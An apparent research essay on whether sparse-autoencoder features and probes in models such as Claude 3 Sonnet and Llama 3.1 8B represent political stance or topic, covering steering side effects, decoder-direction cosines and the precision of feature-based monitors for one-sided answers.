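The simplest explanation is that the pro-life feature contains a direction that Claude uses for right-wing stances on many issues. The left-wing feature's effects support this. Its effect on immigration was 53 per cent of its effect on abortion, compared with 43 per cent for the pro-life feature, so the two features had similar relative effects in opposite political directions. The comparison is rough because the left-wing feature had already pushed anti-immigration choices nearly to zero.

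Claude could have learned such a link from people. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked survey participants for their positions on four issues each and recoded the answers as liberal or conservative. Positions on every pair of issues were positively correlated, but the correlations were far from perfect, and many participants mixed liberal and conservative positions.

Alternatively, the feature may also encode something largely unrelated to partisan side, such as a preference for strict rules, which the anti-abortion and anti-immigration options both call for. Questions about guns would distinguish between the two explanations, because the right favours looser gun rules.

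If steering a pro-life feature changed the model's answers about immigration and religion but not about taxes, the feature would carry social conservatism rather than a general right-wing leaning. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left-right axis confuses different dimensions of politics. Their example is France's National Front, which people usually call far right but which supports left-leaning economic policies. They therefore learn separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social issues.

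The remaining explanation is that steering pushed Claude towards answering at random. Anti-immigration choices started low, so random answers would raise them towards 50 per cent. Suppose the pro-life feature started from 25 per cent, as the left-wing feature did. If Claude guesses on a share $g$ of the questions, the anti-immigration share becomes

$$25(1-g) + 50g = 25 + 25g$$

An increase of 21.6 points then requires $g = 0.86$. A model that guessed on 86 per cent of questions would also do very badly on MMLU, and Claude did not. Guessing cannot explain the left-wing feature's effect at all, since that feature moved the answers away from 50 per cent.

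Steering might leave Claude's knowledge intact but make it indifferent between political options. This milder version of the explanation is harder to dismiss. Steering the neutrality feature raised anti-abortion choices from 32 to exactly 50 per cent, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality, but Claude could also score 50 per cent on multiple-choice questions if it were indifferent or no longer attending to them. Steering the pro-life feature could also cause some indifference, at least on issues other than abortion.

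None of these explanations implies that Claude normally uses the pro-life feature to answer questions about immigration. If the feature does not fire on those questions, removing it would change nothing. Multiplicative steering, an untested alternative that Anthropic mentions, should also have no effect in that case, because it rescales a feature's existing activation and a multiple of zero is zero. The off-target effect found with additive steering shows how Claude responds when an anti-abortion direction is added where it would normally be absent.

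### Prompts also spill over to other issues

In their appendix, Durmus and colleagues gave Claude a written opinion to adopt on either abortion or immigration, instead of steering it, and then asked about both issues. This comparison matters a great deal for the impure-feature explanation. The figures below follow the row labels of the original tables because two of the captions are swapped.

| Opinion in the prompt | Anti-abortion choices (%) | Anti-immigration choices (%) |
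|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05 | 40.85 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.45 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05 | 48.45 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced on immigration | 50.65 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85 | 51.9 |
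| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Changing the prompt from "generally for abortion rights" to "generally against abortion" raised anti-abortion choices by 70 points and anti-immigration choices by 35. The off-target effect was half the size of the intended one, a slightly larger share than for the pro-life feature. Neither prompt mentions immigration, and the researchers did not steer any feature. An off-target effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature is impure, since Claude seems to infer one opinion from another. The feature could still be impure, but showing this would require an off-target effect that a matching prompt does not produce.

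By contrast, switching the prompt from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition changed anti-immigration choices by less than 8 points. The prompt for strong support produced more than twice as many anti-immigration choices as the prompt for milder support. Partisan alignment between the two issues can't explain that increase.

Random answering may be part of the reason. Under the three prompts that were balanced, cautious or hostile towards immigration, Claude chose the anti-abortion option 50 to 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. Even when told to strongly oppose immigration, Claude chose the anti-immigration option only 55 per cent of the time. A factual control question would have shown whether these prompts changed Claude's opinions or merely disrupted its answers.

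Steering may also have different off-target effects once a user or developer gives the model a persona. Kozlowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which the alignment between two directions strongly predicted how much steering along one affected answers about the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that telling the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican changed many of these alignments.

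### Steering party features in Llama 3.1 8B

In the revised 2026 version of *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B along six directions, one at a time. Two were political features from the five in the tweet analysis, 9036 (anti-Biden rhetoric) and 19268 (progressive advocacy). Three were features for register, and the sixth was the partisan direction from the probe. Tam tested each direction on 12 prompts at strengths of -6, -3, 0, 3 and 6, which gave 360 outputs per model.

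The clearest result came from a prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "DEI programs in the federal government are". Without steering, the base model completed this with "not only a good idea, they are the law". With feature 9036 at strength 6, it described them as "a joke" and as being about "race, race, and race". The Instruct model described the programmes in neutral terms with and without steering. On a prompt about cooking steak, both models still gave ordinary cooking advice when steered.

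The tweets that most activate feature 9036 don't discuss diversity programmes, so steering's effect on that subject is off-target. Either a general right-wing feature or a feature for attacks of any kind could produce it. A prompt about something the right supports could distinguish the two. If the steered base model also ridiculed the conservative Heritage Foundation, the feature would represent attack rhetoric rather than a partisan side.

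The results for feature 19268 are weaker evidence about stance, because the base model already supported diversity programmes and abortion access without steering and so had little room to move left. On abortion, steering changed the model's arguments but not its stance. The steered text began with the same words as the unsteered text, "a right, not a privilege", and then criticised the Hyde Amendment, which bans federal funding for abortion.

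Tam also reports how far each feature moved the model's partisan score, which is the projection of the model's activation onto the partisan direction. At strength 6, feature 9036 moved the score by 1.46, a register feature for energy, taxes and spending moved it by 1.29, and the partisan direction itself moved it by 12. The shifts are the same in both models because they result from adding one vector to another and don't depend on what the model then writes. Tam takes them as evidence that the Instruct model's representations still respond to steering. But any vector with a component along the partisan direction would produce such a shift, so the shifts can't show that the features carry political content.

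The experiment did not test random directions as a control. A base model can continue an opinionated sentence in many plausible ways, and a push in any direction might change which continuation it produces. Without knowing how often random vectors of length 6 turn the base model against diversity programmes, it is hard to say how much of the change is due to feature 9036 in particular. Tam also judged the outputs by reading them and printed a few examples, all at strength 6, but did not count how many changed stance. Raters who didn't know which direction produced each text could count these.

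### Is the Instruct model immune?

Tam concludes that alignment training stops these directions from affecting the text. That conclusion seems too strong, because in earlier experiments in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam reversed the stance of the same Instruct model by steering along the whole partisan direction. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be a fairer way to provide healthcare when steered left, and called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

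The difference may come from how strongly the steering affects the model. Feature 9036 moves the partisan score only about an eighth as far as the partisan direction does at the same strength, so the Instruct model may just need stronger steering. The base model did respond to the weaker steering, which suggests that alignment training at least made the model less sensitive. Prompt format may also explain the difference, because the Instruct model continued the prompt's last sentence in the earlier experiments but mostly started a new reply in the later ones. The two sets of experiments probably presented the prompts differently, and a model may be easier to steer in the middle of an opinionated sentence than at the start of an answer to a user.

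The whole partisan direction did not control stance reliably either. When Tam used the prompt "Packing the Supreme Court would be", steering the model left produced a warning, attributed to Barack Obama, that adding justices would be a "grave threat" to democracy. Steering it right produced text that mentioned a "power grab by Trump" and then argued that enlarging the Court would be constitutional. Democrats have been more open to adding justices than Republicans, so each text took the side expected of the other party. The direction seems to have influenced whom the model mentioned more reliably than what it argued.

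Tam also steered the model on prompts without explicit political content. Asked where in the United States to move, the model listed Austin, Portland and Seattle when steered left and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Tam describes the answers about which car to buy and how to power a home as unaffected, but the printed car answers differ. The model recommended a Honda CR-V when steered left and a Tesla or a Prius when steered right. This difference has no obvious partisan meaning and could come from random variation in sampling. The size of that variation is hard to judge without repeated unsteered answers, and the same uncertainty applies to the city lists.

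### Input features and output features

Anthropic's researchers picked features by the texts that activate them, but the effects of steering those features often did not match the texts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some features, which they call input features, mainly detect patterns in what the model reads, while others, which they call output features, mainly influence what it writes.

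To tell them apart, they start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model processes the neutral words "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked token from the list. They then compute

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

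where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank among all possible next tokens and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. A feature has a high output score if strengthening it makes the model likely to write what the decoder direction promotes.

One feature in Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths does little, and at high strength the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, for hair, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

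Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high mostly in the first half of the layers, and output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those in the layers between tended to score low on both. If Llama is similar, Tam's features from layer 18 of 32 are in these middle layers, where the activating texts and promoted words don't help much in predicting the effect of steering. Feature 15600, the abortion feature from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, is in the last third, where steering is more likely to affect the output.

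Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature in Gemma 2 9B, combining ratings for whether the text contained the concept, was fluent and followed the instruction. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 1.9 and 1.2 times over the unfiltered features. They report a larger gain of two to three times because they compare their scores with another group's lower results for SAE steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07 at both layers.

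A high output score still does not guarantee that a feature represents a stance. A feature that makes the model write "unborn" would score high even if half of the resulting texts argued for legal abortion. For political features, the change in $L(\alpha)$ on the bills is a better output score because it depends on which side the model's answers favor.

The mismatch also affects features chosen by a probe, as Tam's were. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features with large regression coefficients on several tasks and then steered with them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects on the same scale. Depending on the setting, 21 to 50 per cent of the coefficients had the opposite sign to the steering effect, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. The steering steps were very small, but the result is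 a reason not to assume that a feature common in Republican tweets will push a model to the right.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features with the highest activation statistics are not the best to steer with. Off-target effects might be easier to predict. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) partly predicts from simple statistics how consistently a feature acts across contexts and how much it disturbs other features. But the useful statistics differ between models and dictionaries, so a rule learned on Gemma might fail on Llama.

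### The steering grid

Most researchers check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) propose steering with a single feature, several features together, and random directions of matched size, each at several positive and negative strengths. They applied this method to how small chat models talk about themselves rather than to politics, but their findings are directly relevant to the political experiments.

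Testing a feature at several steering strengths can reveal a second effect that its label does not mention. A feature in Gemma 2 2B was labelled as relating to disclaimers such as "as an AI". Steering against it at a moderate strength reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97 to 61 per cent, but also raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6 to 100 per cent. The text stayed as varied as before, so the output had not broken down. Steering a "pro-life" feature might similarly produce a religious or parental voice at some strengths, and a test at one strength would miss it.

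An apparent second effect of steering can also be damage to the model's output. For a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "metaphysical questions", philosophical vocabulary rose and then fell as the strength increased, but at the highest strength 89 per cent of the outputs were loops or nonsense. Common checks for broken text flag single words repeated many times or very short answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these checks flagged nothing although the vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal, because the model was repeating whole phrases. They therefore compare the ratio of distinct words to total words with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. Without this comparison, a steered model that repeats one party's slogan could pass the common checks and be counted as a success for stance steering.

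Steering several features together can have effects that steering any one of them alone does not. When the researchers suppressed three features in Qwen one at a time at a moderate strength, the model's recipes stayed intact. Suppressing all three together produced recipes that kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. It found none in 360 answers with five other sets of three features, although those sets damaged the text in other ways.

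Steering three features together makes a larger push than steering one at the same strength, so a fair comparison has to match their sizes. Three unit vectors at right angles add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so a single feature or a random direction needs 1.73 times the strength to match. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, suppressing three features together broke 21 per cent of answers to everyday requests, while suppressing one feature at the original strength broke none. At matched size, the single feature broke 12.5 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from 21 per cent with so few answers. Much of the joint effect in this model therefore came from the size of the push.

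Random directions of the same size broke none of 120 answers in that comparison, and in Qwen they produced the meaningless codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Beating random directions is therefore a fairly easy test, which a political feature might pass just because feature directions disturb the model more than random ones do. The control should also include unrelated features at the same size, such as one for cooking or football. If steering with the football feature turns Llama's base model against diversity programmes as often as feature 9036 does, the effect has little to do with politics.

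Joint steering also offers a way to take merged features apart. Suppose one feature for opposition to abortion has the decoder direction $(t+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and another for support has $(t-s)/\sqrt{2}$, with $t$ for the topic and $s$ for the stance, as before. Then

$$\frac{t+s}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{t-s}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,t, \qquad \frac{t+s}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{t-s}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,s$$

Adding both features should make the model talk more about abortion without changing its position. Adding one and subtracting the other should change its position without making it mention abortion in unrelated answers, such as recipes. If both are topic features with misleading labels, the second combination should barely change its position.

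*SAE-SSV* (2025) combines several features into a steering direction for political polarity in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature is labeled "References to political ideologies and their implications in legislation", which names a subject but no side. The weighted combination may cancel the topic the features share and leave a difference in stance that none of their labels mentions. Running the bill questions with each feature alone and then with the full combination would test this.

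## The geometry of political features

Adding or subtracting two merged features isolates topic or stance only if both features contain the same topic and stance components. A researcher can check this from the SAE's weights, without running the model, by calculating the cosine between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and -1 for opposite directions.

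### Cosines between merged features

Let $t_1$ be the topic of abortion, $t_2$ the topic of immigration and $s$ the right-wing stance, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The American right opposes both abortion and immigration, so the four merged features are:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Cosine with "against abortion" |
|---|---|---|
| Against abortion | $(t_1+s)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 |
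| For abortion | $(t_1-s)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 |
| Against immigration | $(t_2+s)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.5 |
| For immigration | $(t_2-s)/\sqrt{2}$ | -0.5 |

The two abortion features are at right angles because their shared topic adds 0.5 to the cosine and their opposed stances subtract 0.5. A researcher who searched the directions most similar or most opposed to "against abortion" would therefore miss its counterpart.

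If each issue had its own stance direction, $s_1$ for abortion and $s_2$ for immigration, all the cosines in the table except the first would be 0.

These values also depend on how strong the stance is relative to the topic. If the features point along $t+bs$ and $t-bs$, the cosines are

$$\frac{b^2}{1+b^2} \;\text{ for the same side of two issues,} \qquad \frac{1-b^2}{1+b^2} \;\text{ for opposite sides of one issue.}$$

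With $b = 0.5$, "against abortion" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "for abortion" and 0.2 with "against immigration". Its nearest neighbour is therefore "for abortion", and changes to "against immigration" only when $b$ exceeds about 0.71. A map that places similar features close together could therefore group them by issue in one model and by party in another, even though both models' features merge topic with stance.

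### Does the difference point the same way on every issue?

Subtracting "for" from "against" avoids this problem because it removes the topic:

$$\frac{t_1+s}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{t_1-s}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,s = \frac{t_2+s}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{t_2-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The two difference vectors are parallel, with a cosine of 1, and they stay parallel for any value of $b$. If stance is specific to each issue, the vectors are $\sqrt{2}\,s_1$ and $\sqrt{2}\,s_2$, which are unrelated and have a cosine of 0.

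A real model may fall between these cases, as the general and topic-specific neurons in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* suggest. Suppose the difference vector for issue $i$ is $g + u_i$, where $g$ is common to all issues, $u_i$ belongs to that issue alone, and all these parts are at right angles. If the $u_i$ have equal length, the cosine between the difference vectors of two issues is

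$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 0.5 would mean that the two issues share half of the squared length. There is no reason to expect a cosine of 1, since even among the people surveyed for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, positions on many issues did not align closely with the left-right axis.

Adding the topic of guns to abortion and immigration makes it possible to tell whether a shared direction represents the right or opposition in general, because the right supports the proposition that the magazine limit should be 20 rounds rather than 12. If the direction represents the right, "against minus for" on that proposition should point the opposite way from "against minus for" on abortion, with a cosine near -1. If it represents opposition to any proposal, the cosine should be near 1.

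Researchers can run the same test without an SAE by averaging the model's activations over the texts on each side of an issue in the crossed test set and subtracting one average from the other. Hu and colleagues start from similar differences between left-wing and right-wing statements to learn separate directions for different areas of politics. Running both versions distinguishes faults in the SAE from properties of the model. If the differences between average activations are parallel across issues but no feature points along them, the model has a shared stance direction that the SAE did not isolate.

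Decoder directions are fixed after training, but differences between activations depend on the prompt. Kozlowski and colleagues found that representations consistent with a liberal or conservative persona form in the second half of a model's layers. The texts for every issue should therefore be presented with the same instructions, or a change of persona could be mistaken for a difference between issues.

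### Cosines that arise by chance

Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 between two features chosen in advance is therefore 32 standard deviations from zero.

Searching a whole dictionary for the best match turns up higher cosines by chance than comparing two features picked in advance. Among 32,768 random directions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.065 with it. Unrelated features in a real SAE may well have larger cosines than random vectors, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Cosines between features for cooking, football and other unrelated subjects give a more realistic baseline.

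A cosine near 0 is very weak evidence that two features have different functions. Almost any two directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles, including "for abortion" and "against abortion" in the table, which concern the same topic. Models also rely on nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea by describing an activation as a sum of many sparse features, where the cosine between any two feature directions is at most some small $\delta$ in absolute value, regardless of what the features mean.

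### When similar features belong to one larger feature

A high cosine between two features is also ambiguous. Engels and colleagues argue that some of a model's features need two or more dimensions. In GPT-2, a small early language model, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle. An SAE could rebuild any point on the circle's plane from two directions, but both features would have to be active at once. Sparsity discourages this, so the dictionary tends to learn many directions in the plane, each close to the points it has to rebuild. Neighbouring features have high cosines because they represent nearby parts of the same circle.

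Political positions might also lie in a plane, for example with an economic axis and a social axis. Six features spaced evenly around that plane would have cosines of 0.5 with their neighbours, -0.5 with the next pair and -1 with the feature opposite. The table of merged features also contains 0.5 and -0.5, so a single cosine of 0.5 fits both arrangements. The full set of cosines distinguishes them, because merged features for opposite sides of one issue are at right angles when $b = 1$, and the four merged features span three dimensions instead of two.

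Engels and colleagues find such groups by linking all pairs of features whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treating each linked set as a cluster. They then rebuild the model's activations from each cluster alone and examine the shape the points form. With a threshold of 0.4, this method would group "against abortion" with "against immigration" and "for abortion" with "for immigration", so the clusters would look like two general partisan features. With $b = 0.5$, it would produce one cluster per issue. Rebuilding the activations for the crossed test set from each cluster would show which texts the cluster covers and whether their points form a few separate groups or a continuous range of positions.

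Engels and colleagues' formal test for a truly multi-dimensional feature may mislead on politics. A feature passes if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Issue and side are correlated in most political text, so a topic and a stance could pass as a single feature even if the model uses them separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and does not involve interventions. They also found few multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and the clear examples were days, months and years.

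### Is there a shared partisan direction to recover?

Probes suggest that language models represent political stance along a linear direction. For *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three older chat models, including Llama 2 7B, to write statements by each of 552 US politicians. They trained linear probes on the models' attention heads to predict each politician's position on a left-right scale that political scientists derive from votes. For unseen politicians, predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. Non-linear probes did no better overall.

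Without further training, the probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Steering along the probe directions moved the models' essays in the expected direction on all nine issues tested, most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. A direction learned from politicians' names would be very unlikely to do this if the models represented the stance on each issue entirely separately.

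However, the direction may not be the only representation of stance, and the uneven steering results suggest that it isn't equally relevant to every issue. Kim and colleagues' prompts also named a politician or an outlet, so their results show that the models represent which camp a speaker belongs to. The crossed test set could show whether an unsigned argument against abortion activates the same direction.

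### How much of the direction the dictionary keeps

Tam's probes on congressional tweets come closer to that question because they use only the text of each tweet. In layers 0 to 4 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes barely separated the parties, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.70. The AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little afterwards. From that layer on, probes trained on different parts of the data pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of about 0.9 or higher.

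At layer 18, Tam reports three AUCs that bear on the dictionary:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the full activations | 0.935 |
| Probe on the SAE's sparse code | 0.911 |
| Difference between the parties' average activations | 0.715 |

The first two come from cross-validation. Tam's abstract gives 0.945 for the full activations, a less conservative estimate that should not be compared with the 0.911.

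The SAE keeps most of the party information but spreads it across many features. An average feature is active on about 372 of the 190,491 tweets. If half of all tweets are Republican and such a feature fires only on Republican ones, its AUC is 0.502, because it misses more than 99 per cent of Republican tweets. An AUC of 0.911 therefore requires combining many such features, or a few that fire far more often. Tam similarly concludes that partisanship at this depth occupies more directions than 64 active features can fully express. In the last layer the SAE code reaches 0.944, about the same as the full activations, so the loss is specific to the middle of the network.

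These results concern party, which reflects topic and register as well as stance. The missing 0.024 could be either stance or vocabulary that the SAE failed to encode. Comparing the two probes on tweets about a single issue, labelled by stance, would show which.

Tam interprets the low AUC of the simple difference as a sign that partisanship is multi-dimensional. That may be true, but the gap between 0.715 and 0.935 doesn't show it, since the probe also uses only one direction. The two methods weight that direction differently. The best linear separator for two groups with the same normally distributed variation is

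$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ are the parties' average activations and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each party. The simple difference omits $\Sigma^{-1}$, so it gives full weight even to directions in which tweets vary a great deal for other reasons.

Suppose the party averages differ by 1 along each of two directions, and tweets within each party vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first and 2.5 along the second. The simple difference between the averages weights the two directions equally and has an AUC of 0.71. The best separator gives the first direction 25 times the weight of the second and has an AUC of 0.93. These values are close to Tam's, but in this example the whole gap comes from noise.

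A feature can have a low cosine with the partisan direction without being politically neutral. In the example, a feature along the second direction has a cosine of only 0.04 with the best separator, although the parties differ as much along that direction as along the first.

### Turning published alignments into cosines

Tam measures a feature's alignment as the dot product of its decoder direction with the partisan direction $w$, which is a cosine only if both vectors have length 1. Tam's steering results suggest that at least one does not. If $w$ had length 1, adding 6 times a unit vector along $w$ should raise the partisan score $x \cdot w$ by 6, but the reported increase is 12.

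Dividing each feature's shift by the shift from the partisan direction itself removes the unknown scale, as long as Tam added vectors of equal length in both cases:

| Feature | Tam's description | Shift at strength 6 | Estimated cosine with $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| 19268 | Progressive advocacy | -1.28 | -0.11 |
| 25717 | Register: energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 | 0.11 |
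| 9202 | Register: institutional voice | -1.16 | -0.10 |
| 32143 | Register: formal discourse | 0.44 | 0.04 |

If Tam instead added $w$ without rescaling it, $w$ would have length $\sqrt{2}$ and all five cosines would be 1.41 times as large. The order of the features would not change.

The first four cosines are at least six times the chance spread, but still small. Feature 9036 accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the squared length of the partisan direction. If features were at right angles, making up the whole direction would take at least 67 features this well aligned, or 34 with the larger cosines. This again suggests that the direction combines many features.

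Two of the register features also align with the partisan direction about as closely as the two policy features do. A researcher who looked for stance features by their cosine with that direction could not tell the two kinds apart.

### What the partisan score is made of

Tam also used the SAE to investigate why the Instruct model's partisan scores lean Republican. The average score over the 84 prompts was 0.169, although the answers were balanced. The average Republican tweet scored 0.080 and the average Democratic tweet -0.086. If all these scores are on the same scale, a neutral answer to a question about history can start with a more "Republican" score than a typical Republican tweet, so the score alone is not a reliable measure of stance in texts the probe wasn't trained on.

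Replacing the activation with its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ splits the score into three parts:

$$x \cdot w = b_{\mathrm{dec}} \cdot w + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w) + \varepsilon \cdot w$$

| Part | Average value | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 | 8% |

The decoder bias contributes the same amount on every prompt. Tam explains this contribution as the average position of the congressional tweets used to train the SAE. The published numbers don't quite fit this explanation, because the average of all tweets must lie between -0.086 and 0.080, and the bias contributes 0.114. Either the scores are on different scales or the bias differs from the average tweet. It's quite possible that the bias differs, since features that fire on nearly every tweet can supply part of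 the average.

These shares explain an average score, not how the model separates two sides. Comparing a text against abortion with a matched text for it cancels the constant:

$$\Delta(x \cdot w) = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,(d_i \cdot w) + \Delta\varepsilon \cdot w$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two texts. If most of the difference in score came from the last term, the stance information along the partisan direction would be missing from the features, even though the error makes up only 8 per cent of the average score.

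The 24 per cent from features is what remains after opposing contributions mostly cancel. On a typical prompt, about 34 active features move the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 move it towards the Democratic side by 0.191.

### A format feature that points Republican

Feature 32143 is the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts, all except the one about cooking a steak. Tam attributes 79.4 per cent of the features' net contribution to this feature, but that percentage is high mainly because the other features nearly cancel each other out. Feature 32143 adds about 0.03, which is 14 per cent of the total push towards the Republican side.

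The tweets that activate the feature most cover the January 6 investigation, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, civil rights, border security, fentanyl and other subjects. They share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited sources and formal investigative language. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets. Tam concludes that the feature tracks this format, which Republicans in the sample happened to use more, and that it fires on the prompts because the Instruct model was trained to give formal, structured answers.

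The published numbers for this feature are inconsistent. Tam gives its alignment as 0.027, but a shift of 0.44 at strength 6 implies 0.073. The 0.027 figure may use the decoder direction at its original length, while the steering experiment rescaled it to length 1. An original length of 0.37 would explain the difference, although Tam describes the alignment as using rescaled directions.

The estimated cosine of 0.04 is only about 2.3 times the spread expected by chance. In a dictionary of 32,768 random directions, about 600 would be at least this close to the partisan direction or its opposite. With the larger estimate of 0.05, about 30 would be. The 18-to-2 split is therefore better evidence of a Republican association than the cosine is.

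The investigative language may also reflect who holds power, since members of Congress who oppose the administration have more reason to send it lists of questions, much as opposition members did in the Canadian parliament. A direct test would present the same arguments for and against a bill as numbered lists and as plain paragraphs. If Tam is right, the feature will fire on the lists from both sides but not on the paragraphs.

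### The same direction can have different effects

Cosine similarities between decoder directions don't capture what makes a feature activate. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) therefore treat each feature as an encoder direction paired with a decoder direction.

Both sets of cosines are worth calculating for political features. The encoder directions of "against abortion" and "against immigration" could be at right angles while their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.5. Each feature would then fire only on its own issue, but steering with either would push the model towards the same political side. The pro-life feature in Claude 3 Sonnet behaved roughly this way.

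Decoder directions predict some effects on the output. Liu and Deng selected features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose weights point to a coherent group of words, such as "frozen" and "freezer". In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing such a feature changed the model's score for its top word more than removing a matched feature without a coherent group did. They tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most, so the effect may differ on other prompts.

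Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts. Removal always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, but later layers process the change differently depending on the rest of the prompt. For each context $i$, they recorded the vector $\Delta_i$ of changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. A simple measure of consistency is the average cosine between these vectors over all pairs of $n$ contexts:

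$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

One study of three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B distinguished two roles for features. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as copying a word. Among value-like features with enough data, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three SAEs had effects in one consistent direction. Another 14 to 36 per cent had effects with some simpler structure, usually across several dimensions. Of 239 features selected on tasks that depend on the prompt, three had effects in one consistent direction.

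If political features are similar, two features with a decoder cosine of 0.5 may have similar effects on one question and unrelated effects on another. But a feature can have inconsistent effects on tokens and still have a consistent effect on stance. In the bill questions, the lower abortion limit is Bill A half the time and Bill B the other half. A feature that always pushes the model towards the lower limit raises the score of "A" in one half and "B" in the other, so its effects point in opposite directions and $C$ is close to 0.

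Hoang and colleagues have a separate category for effects that lie along one line but in both directions, which could cover this case, but only 14 of the value-like features fell into it. Open-ended answers would be harder to classify because a model can express the same stance in many different words. For political features, it is better to convert each answer into the policy it supports before comparing effects across prompts, as the score $L(\alpha)$ does.

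## Consequences for monitors and for steering in use

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot takes sides on immigration. In one month, the chatbot writes 10,000 answers about immigration, and 500 of them argue for one side. The company picks an SAE feature labelled "arguments about immigration", and a reviewer reads every answer that activates it.

### False alarms on neutral answers

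Suppose the feature fires on 90 per cent of the one-sided answers, which is 450, and on 60 per cent of the 9,500 neutral ones, which is 5,700. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that really take a side, is

$$\frac{450}{450 + 5700} \approx 7\%$$

A reviewer who picked answers at random would find a one-sided answer 5 per cent of the time, so the feature saves very little reading. A second feature fires on 90 per cent of the one-sided answers but only 5 per cent of the neutral ones. In 10,000 answers, it correctly flags 450 and raises 475 false alarms, so its precision is 49 per cent.

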